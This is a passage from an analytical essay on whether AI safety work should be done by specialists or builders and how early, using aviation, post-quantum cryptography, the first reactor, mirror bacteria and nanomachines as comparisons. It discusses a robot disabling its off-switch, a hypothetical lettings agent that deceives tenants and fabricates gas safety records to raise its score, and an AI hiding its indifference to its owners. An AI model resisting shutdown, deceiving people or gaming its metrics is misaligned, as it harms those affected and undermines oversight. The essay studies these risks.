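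In simplified form, the system predicts the results of possible plans, discards any plan whose predicted result breaks a guardrail, and carries out whichever of the rest best meets its objective. Suppose a hospital robot has to take a blood sample to the laboratory as fast as possible. The quickest plan is to race down a crowded corridor, but one guardrail forbids moving faster than walking pace within two metres of a person, so the robot discards that plan and takes the lift. The robot's planner can't select a plan it has discarded, whereas fine-tuning a language model only makes bad behaviour less likely, and an unusual prompt may bring it back.

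This check protects people only as well as the robot predicts. If the robot doesn't foresee a child stepping out of a doorway, the plan passes the check and the child gets hurt. The check also protects people only from dangers somebody thought of. A rule about speed won't stop the robot from parking in front of a fire exit. Looking for such gaps is safety research, whatever the job title of the people doing it. LeCun's design would change where the guardrails sit in the machine, but a company that adopted it would still have to decide whether to make them the job of a specialist team or of everyone.

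Russell would build safety into the machine's objective. In slides from 2020, he calls a machine intelligent to the extent that its actions achieve its own objectives, and beneficial to the extent that they achieve ours. A machine with a fixed objective can be intelligent without being beneficial. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off-switch, because it can't fetch coffee once it is switched off, and a more intelligent robot will do this more skilfully. Russell instead proposes a robot whose goal is to satisfy people's preferences, but which is unsure what they are and treats people's behaviour as evidence about them.

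Such a robot has a reason to leave the switch alone. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that its owner would value some action at +10 and a 30% chance that she would value it at −10. If it acts at once, the expected value is 7 − 3 = 4. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it tells her what it plans to do and waits for her to allow or stop it, the expected value is 7, because she stops the action if she would value it at −10. Waiting is the best choice if she always decides correctly. If she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, the expected value of waiting is 7(1 − *e*) − 3*e*, or 7 − 10*e*, which is more than 4 as long as she is wrong less than 30% of the time.

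The slides conclude that for machines of this kind, "The better the AI, the better the outcome!" This is close to the strong form of the integration claim, that nobody has to aim at safety because better AI is safer AI. But the conclusion holds only after researchers have worked out how to build machines with this sort of goal and persuaded the rest of the field to switch to them. Developers don't train current language models this way.

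### Safe parts and safe systems

Jeffrey Snover, a software engineer who retired from Microsoft and Google, argues in his March 2026 essay *AI Safety Is a Category Error* that people are trying to make the wrong thing safe. An AI model is a component, he says, and only a whole system can be safe or unsafe. He compares it to a hard disk, which he thinks can't be called safe until we know how it will be used. If the disk holds the only copy of a hospital's patient records, the system is unsafe. The same disk can be part of a safe system if there are copies in three data centres far apart, but if all three are in Miami, one hurricane could hit them all.

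His AI example, taken from a television comedy, is an app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. The engineer has allowed it only two outputs, so it can't do much damage however clever the model is. If someone puts the same model into a system that recommends diagnoses in a rural emergency room with no doctor present, its mistakes could kill people.

Snover wants engineers to treat AI like any other unreliable part: learn how it fails, decide whether those failures matter for the purpose, detect them when they happen, and have a way to limit the damage. He starts from a method he learned at an MIT workshop, which begins by listing possible losses, meaning anything that would anger a stakeholder. This avoids ambiguity about whose needs a useful system serves, provided engineers count bystanders as stakeholders.

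In *The Difference Between AI Safety and Responsible AI*, Andrew Ng wants people to use AI responsibly and stamp out harmful applications, but he thinks "AI safety" is the wrong name for that and prefers "responsible AI".

Some models can be more dangerous in themselves than others, even though Snover is right that no amount of work on a model can make every use of it safe. A battery that catches fire without warning is dangerous in a phone, a car or a hearing aid. The hot dog app is harmless because it can only say yes or no, but people buy AI agents to do far more than that. An agent that can write programs, send email and spend money has so many possible outputs that its own tendencies largely determine how the system behaves. A capable model with bad aims might also look for ways around the engineer's precautions, which a hard disk doesn't do.

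Snover's method also needs specialists, because product engineers can't design around failure rates that nobody has measured. An engineer can look up a disk's error rate, but no such figures exist for how AI models fail. Snover calls turning vague concerns into measurements the most important unsolved problem in the area, and he admits that nobody has good tools for telling when a model is about to make something up.

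### Failures that nobody reports

Suppose a lettings agency buys an AI agent to look after 2,000 flats. In the first week, the agent sends two families to view the same flat at the same time. They complain to the agency, the agency complains to the developer, and by Friday the developer has fixed the calendar. Wanting to keep a customer is enough reason for the developer to do this, even if nobody there cares about safety.

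Then the agent learns to get higher rents by telling applicants about a rival offer that doesn't exist. If 500 tenants each pay £50 a month too much, they lose £300,000 over a year. The agency earns a tenth of that in extra commission and is happy with the software. The tenants aren't the developer's customers, and most never learn that the rival offer was invented, so the developer hears only that its product works well. That may not change until a court or regulator intervenes.

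The agency also scores the agent on how many flats have an up-to-date gas safety record. Some landlords never answer messages about inspections. Typing in a plausible date raises the agent's score as much as an inspection does, so the agent makes up dates for 40 flats. This is reward hacking. The agency sees complete records, and the tenants have no reason to ask whether the inspections happened. If an uninspected boiler has a one in 1,000 chance each year of poisoning somebody, the agency could expect its first poisoning after about 25 years. By then the developer might have sold the agent to agencies with a million flats between them. At the same rate, 20,000 of those flats would have false records, leading to about 20 poisonings a year.

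Commercial pressure corrects the double booking but rewards the invented rival and the false records. The false records wouldn't be hard to detect. Someone who picked 100 flats at random and rang the gas engineers to check their records would have an 87% chance of finding at least one false entry. But somebody has to make those calls even when all the numbers on the screen look good.

Wiblin put a version of this worry to Kohli. When Windows 98 failed, it showed a blue screen and stopped, whereas a learning system might keep running and do something its makers never intended. Kohli replied that ordinary software can also fail in hidden ways, yet it has become much more reliable. He also warned developers not to leave a defect alone in the hope that nobody will find it, because it will surface by accident or an adversary will find it. His answer is fair for software in general, but he credits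 much of the improvement to decades of work on testing and formal verification (proving mathematically that a program does what it should), and much of that work is done by specialists.

*Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview* (Bensinger, 2019) excerpts an interview in which Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, answered Kohli at more length. Christiano agreed that getting AI to do what people want is closely tied to making it more capable, and he thought people would more likely than not solve the problem. But he distinguished the failures that stop a product from being useful from those most likely to damage civilisation in the long run. A system that can't understand what its user wants is a bad product, so companies will work on that without encouragement. Christiano worried more about a system that understands very well what its user wants but isn't trying to help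 them get it. Such a system could be an excellent product as long as being helpful suited its purposes.

Byrnes argues against the optimistic view that nobody would want to run a machine that is indifferent to people. He notes that slave owners profited from the labour of people who hated them and were waiting for a chance to revolt, and that high-functioning sociopaths can be very competent without caring about others. The owner might not even know that the machine was indifferent, if it hid this as a general hides a planned coup.

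### Waiting for the market

Barak accepts more of the integration claim than most of its critics do. He writes that "safety and alignment are AI capabilities", which become more valuable as people use AI for more important things. A company won't let a model move money between accounts unless the model reliably follows instructions, so it will pay for reliability just as it pays for speed. Barak sees some truth in the idea that AI will therefore become safe without special effort, but he objects that markets and institutions adapt more slowly than AI improves.

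Barak takes commercial flying as an example of an industry with every reason to be safe. It now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall by a factor of about 100, halving roughly every seven and a half years. At that rate, ten years would cut the death rate by a factor of only 2.5, and Barak thinks AI might go from the equivalent of a bicycle to that of a spaceship in the same time. An airline can also measure its safety by counting safe landings, whereas the developer of a general-purpose AI would have no single measure of how safe it is.

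People can be slow to act even when a danger is publicly known and a remedy is available. By 1996, researchers had found weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that nobody has tampered with a file. Practical attacks followed in 2004, and Barak notes that many systems still used MD5 in 2020.

AI might speed up safety research too, and some people hope to build an expert AI researcher first and have it solve alignment before anyone releases powerful agents. Barak doubts there will be a gap between the two. He expects capabilities to improve unevenly and companies to deploy agents as they go, so by the time an AI is a superhuman safety researcher, other AI agents will already be working across the economy. He would rather developers reserved a fixed share of their computing power for safety throughout this process.

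In 2017, Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave an economic reason for doubting the market. According to *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017), he thought that the best safety research was also useful for present-day problems, and that people should do it like any other machine learning research. He divided intelligence into making predictions, acting on them, and having complex goals. Most researchers had worked on the first two, because goals such as winning at Go or recognising handwriting are easy to state. If this continued, AGI might arrive when people still had little experience of giving machines complex goals.

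His own team was trying to correct this. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a system at work, asked which was better, and trained a model to predict the answers. They then only had to ask people about the cases where the model was least certain. The method was useful for any task whose goal is hard to write down, and companies had many such tasks.

The interviewer asked why anyone should work on this for the good of humanity if industry wants systems that do as they are told. Amodei answered that safety and transparency are hard subjects that help to some extent now but much more in the long run, so people will tend to put too little work into them. He added that there were far more promising topics than researchers, so which topics got studied depended heavily on what researchers found interesting. He thought the work mattered more the sooner AGI might come, since a long wait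 would give the study of goals a better chance to catch up.

This is a modest case for specialists, because Amodei wanted their research to be worth doing even for someone with no interest in the long term. He thought this would keep the research connected to experiments. But this standard excludes problems whose solutions have no use yet, which may include some of the failures that worry Christiano.

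Christiano's own argument is about differential progress, meaning progress on safety beyond what the same work adds to capabilities. He considered the average contribution of AI work to differential progress to be zero, almost by definition, because more of everything brings everything forward. Suppose, as an invented example, that a dangerous system takes 1,000 person-years of capabilities research to build and 240 person-years of safety research to make safe. With 100 people on capabilities and 20 on safety, the system is finished after ten years and the safety work after twelve. If both groups grow by a fifth, the system is finished after 8.3 years and the safety work after ten, which is still too late. If instead five people move from capabilities to safety, the system is finished after 10.5 years and the safety work after 9.6.

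Supporters of integration will object that capabilities researchers do safety work too. In this example, if each of them contributed only 4% as much to safety as a full-time safety researcher, without slowing their capabilities work, they would add the equivalent of four people, and 24 people would finish 240 person-years of work in exactly ten years. So a lot depends on how much ordinary development contributes to safety. Researchers have tried to measure this by comparing models' scores on safety and capability tests. If Christiano is right, ordinary development contributes least to solving problems that don't affect sales.

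### What a separate team adds and what it costs

Kohli thought everyone who works in machine learning should ask whether their system is robust, and that some people should work on robustness full time. He didn't want DeepMind to leave safety to a few specialists, as if a company that built bridges had put a few engineers in charge of making sure they didn't fall down. But he led a team devoted to safety and robustness, and he described a second team, for technical AGI safety, that looked at problems expected some years later.

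Such people can, for example, develop methods that a product engineer wouldn't have time to invent. An ordinary test checks a neural network's answer to one input. Kohli's team tried to check infinitely many inputs at once. Kohli compared this to a room, where four walls, a floor and a ceiling enclose infinitely many points.

A small example shows how the method works. Suppose part of a car's network takes two readings, *x* and *y*, and computes 2*x* − *y*, and the car brakes if the result is above 0.4. The engineers want to be sure it brakes whenever *x* is between 0.4 and 0.6 and *y* is between 0.1 and 0.3. The lowest possible result is 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5, so they know the car brakes for every pair of readings in those ranges without testing each one. In a network with many layers, the estimated range tends to grow looser at each layer until it is too wide to be useful, and preventing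 this is a research problem. The method also can't help until someone specifies what the car should do.

Safety specialists can also be more independent of the product. The engineer who built the lettings agent has reasons to believe those gas records are accurate, including her bonus. A colleague whose job is to find false records doesn't have the same reasons, although he works for the same company and may own shares in it. He also has time to look for them. When a release is two weeks away, a team responsible for both speed and safety will usually work on the problems delaying it rather than look for failures nobody has noticed.

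However, specialists may learn about a design only after the important decisions have been made, when the only remedy is an expensive rebuild that they can't order. They may also lose touch with how the systems really work and solve problems that no longer arise. Amodei hoped to prevent this by keeping safety research close to the rest of machine learning. Making safety a separate job also gives everybody else licence to leave it to the specialists. Snover writes that safety specialists who expect to certify a model and hand it over, and engineers who wait for the certificate before they start, "have outsourced their responsibility."

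Christiano's answer was that more people who care about safety should work in ordinary AI development. Doubling the number of AI researchers sounded like a good trade to him if half of them cared a great deal about the long term, even though AI would arrive sooner. The researchers who cared could notice problems and would make many small decisions differently. He would have been happier still if all the additional people worked directly on making AI go well. Wiblin warned that people who take an ordinary AI job, meaning to move into safety later, tend to get stuck in what they are doing and persuade themselves that it is useful.

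So a company has reason to hire safety specialists to look for what the builders miss, and to make sure the builders don't use the specialists as an excuse to neglect safety themselves. This is harder to arrange than it sounds, because the two groups compete for the same money and staff.

### Merging ethics with safety

Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that AI laboratories shouldn't have separate teams for "ethics", which covers things like bias and privacy, and "safety", which covers catastrophes. Merging the two teams is different from integration, though easy to confuse with it. Their main reason is that the two kinds of harm often have the same source. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for a bomb because its training data contained both. They want people who study toxic language to follow research on how models work inside, and people who study deception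 by AI to learn from research on misinformation.

Yudkowsky had objected to this sort of grouping a year earlier. Albergotti (2024), in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, quotes him as wanting different names for stopping AI from killing everyone and for making sure banks use it to lend fairly. In reply to a similar worry, Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that work on catastrophes would still get priority wherever it prevents the most harm, but would no longer get it automatically. That requires someone to be able to compare the two kinds of harm. A laboratory can count unfair loans, but its estimate of the chance of a catastrophe may be little better than a guess, and managers tend to fund work on problems they can count.

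Neither side in this disagreement proposes folding safety into product work. If a laboratory had 15 people working on ethics, 25 on safety and 400 on products, Harding and Kirk-Giannini would combine the ethics and safety staff into one team of 40 whose job is to prevent harm. Someone who accepts the integration claim would move all 40 into product work.

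## What happened with other technologies

The timing and integration claims are about technology in general, so they ought to hold outside AI. Five other technologies offer a rough test: airliners, quantum computers, nuclear reactors, mirror-image bacteria and self-replicating nanomachines. Four things matter in each case: how well people understood the danger when they began safety work, what the work produced, whether specialists or the technology's builders did it, and whether it helped.

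### Airliners

LeCun's example, airliners, is the best case for waiting. Mykel Kochenderfer, who works on collision avoidance at Stanford, gives a similar history in Stanford HAI's *The Evolution of Safety* (2025). Aviation went from the Wright brothers' biplane of 1903 to commercial airliners within a few decades, through small steps, some risk-taking and repeated testing. He compares this to bridge building, where nobody would want the Golden Gate to be their first bridge.

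Engineers discovered how vulnerable the first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet, was to metal fatigue only after fatal crashes. In January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba, killing 35 people, and in April another broke up near Naples, killing 21. De Havilland's engineers knew that repeated loading could crack metal, and had pressurised a test section of the cabin about 16,000 times without a failure. But they had already put the same section under much higher pressure, which happened to strengthen the metal where cracks would have started. After the crashes, government engineers at Farnborough put a whole Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure in its cabin. The cabin burst after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights.

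The Comet's weakness lay in the shape and thickness of its cabin, so nobody could have discovered it in 1925. This supports the timing claim. The case supports the integration claim less well, because the builders' own tests had reassured them and outsiders found the fault.

Some aviation safety work did come before powered flight. Otto Lilienthal died in 1896 after losing control of his glider, and the Wrights decided that control was the main unsolved problem. They learned to steer gliders from 1900 to 1902 and only then added a motor. They were the builders, and they would have needed control even if they hadn't cared about safety, because an aeroplane is useless if nobody can steer it.

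Barak's figures for aviation in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* are about right, but they make flying look somewhat safer than it is. His rate of one fatal accident in 16 million flights matches the Dutch consultancy To70's figure for large passenger aircraft in 2017, an exceptionally safe year. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or about one in 5.8 million. His hundredfold fall in deaths per distance travelled depends on the end year. Deaths per trillion passenger-kilometres fell from about 3,200 in 1970 to about 60 in 2018, a factor of a little over 50. Ending in 2017, when hardly anyone died in an airliner, would make the factor several hundred. A fiftyfold fall in 48 years means that the rate halved roughly every eight and a half years, which still supports Barak's point that the improvement was slow.

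### Codes that a future machine could break

Cryptographers had a much more exact warning than aircraft designers. In 1994 Peter Shor, a mathematician at Bell Labs, published an algorithm that would let a quantum computer quickly find the prime factors of a large number. Nobody had a quantum computer that could run it, but much of the encryption that protects payments and messages depends on the difficulty of factoring or of a related problem that Shor's algorithm also solves.

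Shor's algorithm turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, it starts with a number such as 7 and finds the remainders when powers of 7 are divided by 15. These are 7, 4, 13, 1 and then 7 again, so the pattern repeats every four steps. Half of four is two, so the algorithm computes 7², which is 49, and takes the numbers on either side, 48 and 50. The largest factor 48 shares with 15 is 3, and the largest 50 shares with 15 is 5. These are the prime factors of 15. For a number hundreds of digits long, an ordinary computer would take far too long to find where the pattern repeats. A quantum computer could find it quickly, whether it was built from trapped ions or superconducting circuits. So cryptographers knew which codes would fail and why, even though they knew almost nothing about how the machine would be engineered.

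The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began looking for replacements in 2015. It assessed 82 algorithms from 25 countries and issued the first three standards on 13 August 2024 (NIST 2024). Two rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The third uses different mathematics, and NIST intends it as a backup in case one of the others proves vulnerable.

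Researchers could test the candidates without a quantum computer, because a replacement also has to withstand attacks from ordinary computers. In 2022, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium broke one candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on a single processor core. The selection process was meant to find such weaknesses.

Waiting for a quantum computer to exist would have been a mistake even if it were still decades away, because attackers can copy encrypted messages now and read them once they have one. Suppose a hospital needs 10 years to change its encryption and must keep each record secret for 20. A record it sends just before finishing the change must stay secret until 30 years from now, so a quantum computer that arrives within those 30 years will expose some records. The cryptographer Michele Mosca wrote the general rule that there is a problem whenever x + y > z, where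 x is how long the data must stay secret, y is how long the change takes and z is how long until a quantum computer arrives.

Even Hanson's rule, to start a field when the years left match the years it takes to build, would have favoured an early start on post-quantum encryption. NIST's selection took eight years, and NIST estimates that earlier changes of encryption took 10 to 20 years from the standard to full use, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. That makes 18 to 28 years. Some experts see a significant chance of a code-breaking quantum computer between 2029 and 2031. If it arrives in 2031, the rule gives a starting date between 2003 and 2013, so NIST was slightly late. NIST would have had much less to choose from if academic cryptographers had not been studying lattices since the 1990s.

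No known quantum computer can break these codes, according to MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses*. The article covers a November 2026 briefing at which Ari Schwartz, managing director of cybersecurity services at the law firm Venable, said that policymakers often pay for security after an incident. "If we do that in this case, we lose," he said. The US government has already set deadlines for the change. Its most sensitive civilian systems must use the new methods to exchange keys by the end of 2030 and the new digital signatures by the end of 2031, and NIST will disallow the old methods after 2035 (Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026)).

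The new standards may also have weaknesses. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that an algorithm it had developed had lowered its "long-term confidence" in two major post-quantum standards (The Korea Times, *Why the race is on to protect encryption from AI and quantum*, 2026). Two days later the US National Security Agency called unspecified discoveries by AI companies a significant threat to cryptographic systems, while the White House cyber office and the cybersecurity agency CISA saw no immediate or widespread danger. So part of this early work may turn out to be wrong. Even so, the internet company Cloudflare says post-quantum encryption already protects 73% of the human traffic on its network.

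Specialists did nearly all of the work of protecting encryption from quantum computers. Some were employees of companies that build quantum computers, such as IBM, but building a better quantum computer does not protect anyone's bank account. The strong form of the integration claim, that a system which works well will turn out safe, fails here because a quantum computer that works perfectly threatens encryption.

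### The first reactor

The builders did more of the safety work on the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team assembled under the stands of a Chicago football stadium in November 1942. By then physicists understood the danger well. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the split releases more neutrons, which can split more atoms. Whether the reaction grows depends on k, the average number of new splits that each split causes. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

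The chain reaction in Fermi's Chicago pile could have grown too fast for anyone to stop. In a pile of graphite and uranium, a generation of neutrons takes roughly a thousandth of a second. The Chicago pile reached a k (the ratio of neutrons in one generation to those in the previous one) of 1.0006, at which the reaction needs ln 2 / 0.0006, or about 1,155 generations, to double. If fission released every neutron immediately, that would take a little over a second. Luckily, around one percent of the neutrons come out late. As long as k exceeds 1 by less than the late neutrons' share, the reaction can't grow without them, so their delay slows it down. With its control strips fully out, the pile doubled in intensity about once a minute, slowly enough for a person to push a strip back in.

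The physicists didn't leave this to luck. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account of 1945, writes that they realised early how much the delay would help and repeated the older measurements because so much depended on them. In a report dated 15 May 1942, three of them, Snell, Nedzel and Ibser, described aiming a cyclotron's beam at a target beside 106 pounds of uranium oxide. They switched off the beam and filmed the dials of a neutron counter as the late neutrons arrived, sometimes for 13 minutes. About 1% of all the neutrons came at least a hundredth of a second late and about 0.07% at least a minute late. (Smyth's main text has 0.7% for the second figure, but the decay rates Smyth prints in an appendix work out at 0.07%.)

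The team could not settle the pile's design until that July, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982). So its most important safety measurement came before the final design, though after the basic idea of setting lumps of uranium in graphite. That refutes the claim that safety research must wait for a finished machine, but not the more usual claim that it must wait for a basic design. The delay is also a property of uranium and would have been the same in a pile of any shape.

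Fermi's team also kept the reaction from starting by accident while they stacked bricks. They put strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, into slots in the pile, and any one strip was enough to stop the reaction. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes how they tracked their progress. Each night they left a metal foil near the centre, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. They then divided the square of the pile's effective radius by this activity. As the pile nears the size at which the reaction sustains itself, the activity approaches infinity, so the ratio approaches zero. The ratio was 390 at the fifteenth layer of bricks, 25 at the fifty-first and 9.5 at the fifty-fourth. A straight line through the last two values reaches zero just before layer 56. They stopped at layer 57. Smyth calls it fortunate that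 the strips were in place from the start, because the pile approached the critical point earlier than expected.

For the first run, on 2 December, they had an automatic control rod, a second rod operated by hand, and a weighted emergency rod hanging from a rope. Norman Hilberry stood by with an axe to cut the rope, and three more men waited on a platform to flood the pile with a cadmium solution. "I felt silly as hell," Hilberry recalled (Argonne's *Atoms forge a Scientific Revolution*). The automatic rod slammed into the pile once that morning, but only because somebody had set its trigger too low (Atomic Archive's *Assembly for the Test*).

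The weak point was the choice of site for the experiment. Arthur Compton, who headed the laboratory, had planned to run it in a forest about 25 miles away, but the construction workers went on strike and Fermi suggested the campus (UChicago News' *Race to the first nuclear chain reaction*). Compton agreed without telling either General Groves, who ran the bomb project, or the committee overseeing it (Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*). The pile had no radiation shielding and no cooling system. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* quotes the official historians, who called it a gamble to try "a possibly catastrophic experiment" in such a crowded city. Fermi's calculations were right, but the people who most wanted the experiment to go ahead had decided for everyone in Chicago that it was safe enough.

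Radiation safety was a job for specialists from the beginning. The laboratory set up a Health Division in the summer of 1942, where the physicist Ernest Wollan led the first group to work on radiation safety full time. *It Belonged to Wollan* (1996), in the Health Physics Society's Newsletter, reports that he calculated the pile's shielding requirements. He seems to have spent part of the run outside the stadium with a survey instrument, checking his calculations. His group later produced the first standardised film badges, which recorded how much radiation each worker had received. Wollan worked beside the builders and knew them well, much as Kohli recommends for AI.

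Later reactors failed in ways that the people who built the first one could not have foreseen. At Chernobyl in 1986, the control rods had graphite sections at their ends, which briefly sped up the reaction in part of the core as the rods went in. This fault, like the one in the Comet airliner's cabin, was specific to one design.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of gloves. Every known organism builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can make some of the opposite versions, but nobody can make a whole cell out of them.

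Several biologists wanted to create a mirror cell. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota was one of them, but she gave up the project after she and others began to ask what such a cell would do if it escaped. On 12 December 2024 she and 37 colleagues published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science*, together with a technical report of about 300 pages. They thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, and argued that nobody should create them unless strong new evidence showed they would be safe.

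Their main argument is that much of the immune response to mirror bacteria might never begin. When ordinary bacteria infect a person, immune cells use enzymes to cut bacterial proteins into fragments and display them, which helps other cells recognise the invader. These enzymes fit proteins of the usual handedness, and chemists have seen in the laboratory that they have great difficulty cutting mirror-image ones. For a similar reason, viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect mirror bacteria. One objection is that mirror bacteria would starve because most of the food around them would have the wrong handedness. Their reply was that some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and that ordinary bacteria can already live on them.

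Adamala and her colleagues could make this argument without a blueprint because the property that worries them, handedness, is what defines a mirror bacterium. Any mirror bacterium would have it, however somebody built it. The authors included immunologists, who knew about the danger, as well as ecologists and experts on biological weapons. Others had hoped to make mirror cells themselves, so they had something to give up.

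In 2025 scientists met to discuss the warning at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June and in Manchester in September, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium. Many of the scientists agreed that nobody should make a mirror bacterium, but they disagreed about where research toward one should stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, could make drugs that last longer in the body because our enzymes can't break them down. It would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a mirror cell.

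The warning about mirror bacteria came before any company sold them, so nobody had to close a factory. But if everyone heeds it, nobody will find out whether the bacteria would have spread in the environment or quickly died.

### Nanomachines that never arrived

The engineer Eric Drexler gave a similar warning in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined machines about the size of large molecules that could build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If each machine took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, one would become about 69 billion in ten hours. Machines that could feed on plants and soil might keep copying themselves until they had consumed everything alive, a scenario people called grey goo.

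The Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, held a workshop in Monterey in February 1999 to draft safety guidelines and published a version in June 2000. The guidelines were fairly specific, even though nobody knew how to build a replicator. Under the guidelines, no replicator should be able to copy itself in a natural environment. Designers could ensure this by making replicators depend on a fuel or component that doesn't occur in nature, or on instructions transmitted from outside, so that they would stop copying when the transmission stopped.

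The same year, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas worked out some physical limits on self-replicating nanomachines in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators*. Replicators release heat as they work, whatever their design. He estimated that a swarm slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need around 20 months to consume the biosphere, while a faster one would run hotter and be easier to detect. The calculation about dust and a starship uses the same sort of reasoning.

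The Monterey work on the safety of self-replicating nanomachines hasn't been of any practical use, because nobody has built the machines. The chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that they were impossible, since a device couldn't pick up and place single atoms as Drexler wanted. Drexler disagreed, but in 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued in *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* that nobody would need free-roaming replicators anyway, because a fixed factory could do the job better. That same year, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the field and found no evidence that self-replicating machines were coming. They were more concerned about tiny manufactured particles in ordinary products. In 2008 researchers in Edinburgh reported that long carbon nanotubes injected into mice caused damage like that from asbestos. The people in Monterey had concentrated on the wrong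 danger, since nanotubes have no moving parts and don't copy themselves.

They hadn't put much work into it, though. A workshop and a few drafts would have been a reasonable precaution against even a small chance of grey goo. The publicity may have done more harm. Drexler came to regret it because, for years, nanotechnology made people think first of the end of the world. Hanson feared that long-running alarm about AI could have a similar effect.

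### Describing the danger without the design

| Technology | What people knew when safety work began | What the work produced | Who did it | Was it useful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | General causes of failure, but few of the particular ones | Better designs, training and warning systems | Builders, regulators and outside investigators | Very, after many deaths |
| Quantum code-breaking | Which codes would fail, and why | Three US standards by 2024, with a backup | Mostly cryptographers | Widely used, but untested against a quantum computer |
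| First reactor | How the reaction grows and what stops it | Control rods, measurements of late neutrons, radiation monitoring | Builders, with specialists on radiation | Yes, at once |
| Mirror bacteria | Why immune systems might miss them | A warning and proposals for a moratorium | Would-be builders and outside experts | Nobody knows yet |
| Self-replicating nanomachines | That uncontrolled copying would be dangerous | Design guidelines | Promoters of the technology | Not so far |

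These cases suggest that early safety work succeeds when people can specify the dangerous property without knowing the full design. Cryptographers knew from Shor's algorithm what any large quantum computer could do. Uranium fission produces delayed neutrons whatever the shape of the pile. But the faults in the Comet's cabin and Chernobyl's control rods were specific to their designs, and engineers found them too late.

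Nanotechnology meets this condition as well as any of the other technologies. Uncontrolled copying is easy to define, and the remedies in the guidelines would apply to many designs. Yet the work was of no use, so the condition can't be sufficient; the technology also has to arrive. In the earlier example of dividing 100 units of labour, it always arrived eventually. If it might never arrive, the expected value of both early and late work falls, but only people who wait can find out, before doing any work, that it isn't coming.

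The nanotechnology guidelines also lacked a way to check the remedies. Castryck and Decru could break SIKE on an ordinary computer, and Fermi's team could see each morning how close their pile was to running, but nobody could test whether a replicator would stop when its artificial fuel ran out or find a substitute. Much early thinking about AI had the same problem. The claim that a capable system would resist being switched off applies to many designs, but it is far less exact than Shor's algorithm. Researchers can't use it to predict how hard a given system would resist or whether a given remedy would work.

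Five cases can't establish how often early safety work succeeds. These five are here because they are well documented and turned out differently. Early efforts that came to nothing usually leave few records, unless they attracted wide public interest, as grey goo did. The cases also can't show that specifying the danger made the difference. Governments and companies were already spending heavily on reactors when Fermi's team measured late neutrons, and on quantum computers when NIST chose its standards, whereas hardly anybody was funding self-replicating machines. Perhaps early work succeeds when somebody is already determined to build the technology. That explanation fits the five outcomes at least as well, and it would also favour starting early on AI.

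The cases are an even weaker guide to a danger that adapts. Uranium, cabin metal and bacteria don't plan, although bacteria evolve. Cryptography is the only one of the five cases in which defenders face intelligent opponents who study each defence and look for a way round it. It is also the only one in which somebody may already have found a weakness before the machine has arrived.

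## What became of safety research done before capable systems existed

AI now has its own record to compare with those of aircraft and reactors. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, nobody had a single AI system that could draft a letter, explain a joke and write a short program, but people had been working for years on the safety of much stronger systems. If the timing claim is right, most of that work should have turned out useless. Some of it did, but a training method from 2017 ended up in ChatGPT, and a problem researchers illustrated in 2016 with an imaginary cleaning robot now makes it harder to measure how capable models are.

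### Learning from human preferences

In reinforcement learning, a program tries things and a formula called the reward scores the results. Nobody can write a formula for some goals, and for these Amodei's team at OpenAI asked people to compare video clips instead. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It works in a loop:

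1. The agent acts, at first more or less at random.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the clips that people prefer.
4. The agent trains to get high scores from the reward model, which produces new behaviour for people to compare.

The reward model turns scores into predictions about people's choices. If it gives the two clips total scores of S₁ and S₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

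e^S₁ / (e^S₁ + e^S₂).

If the reward model scores the first clip 2 and the second 1, the predicted chance that a person will prefer the first is 73%. If the person picks the second, training adjusts the model to shrink the gap between the scores. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting how often one will beat the other. Because people also make careless mistakes, the team assumed that they answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the prediction to 71%.

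An agent may need thousands of hours of practice, far more than anyone could watch. People had to judge less than 1% of it, and a reward model scored the rest. The team used 700 comparisons of short clips for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, which took people between 30 minutes and five hours. The simulated robots did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. Results on the games were mixed. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level with real human feedback, perhaps because the clips were confusing. The team also used 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, to teach a simulated hopping robot to do backflips, a task nobody had a formula for.

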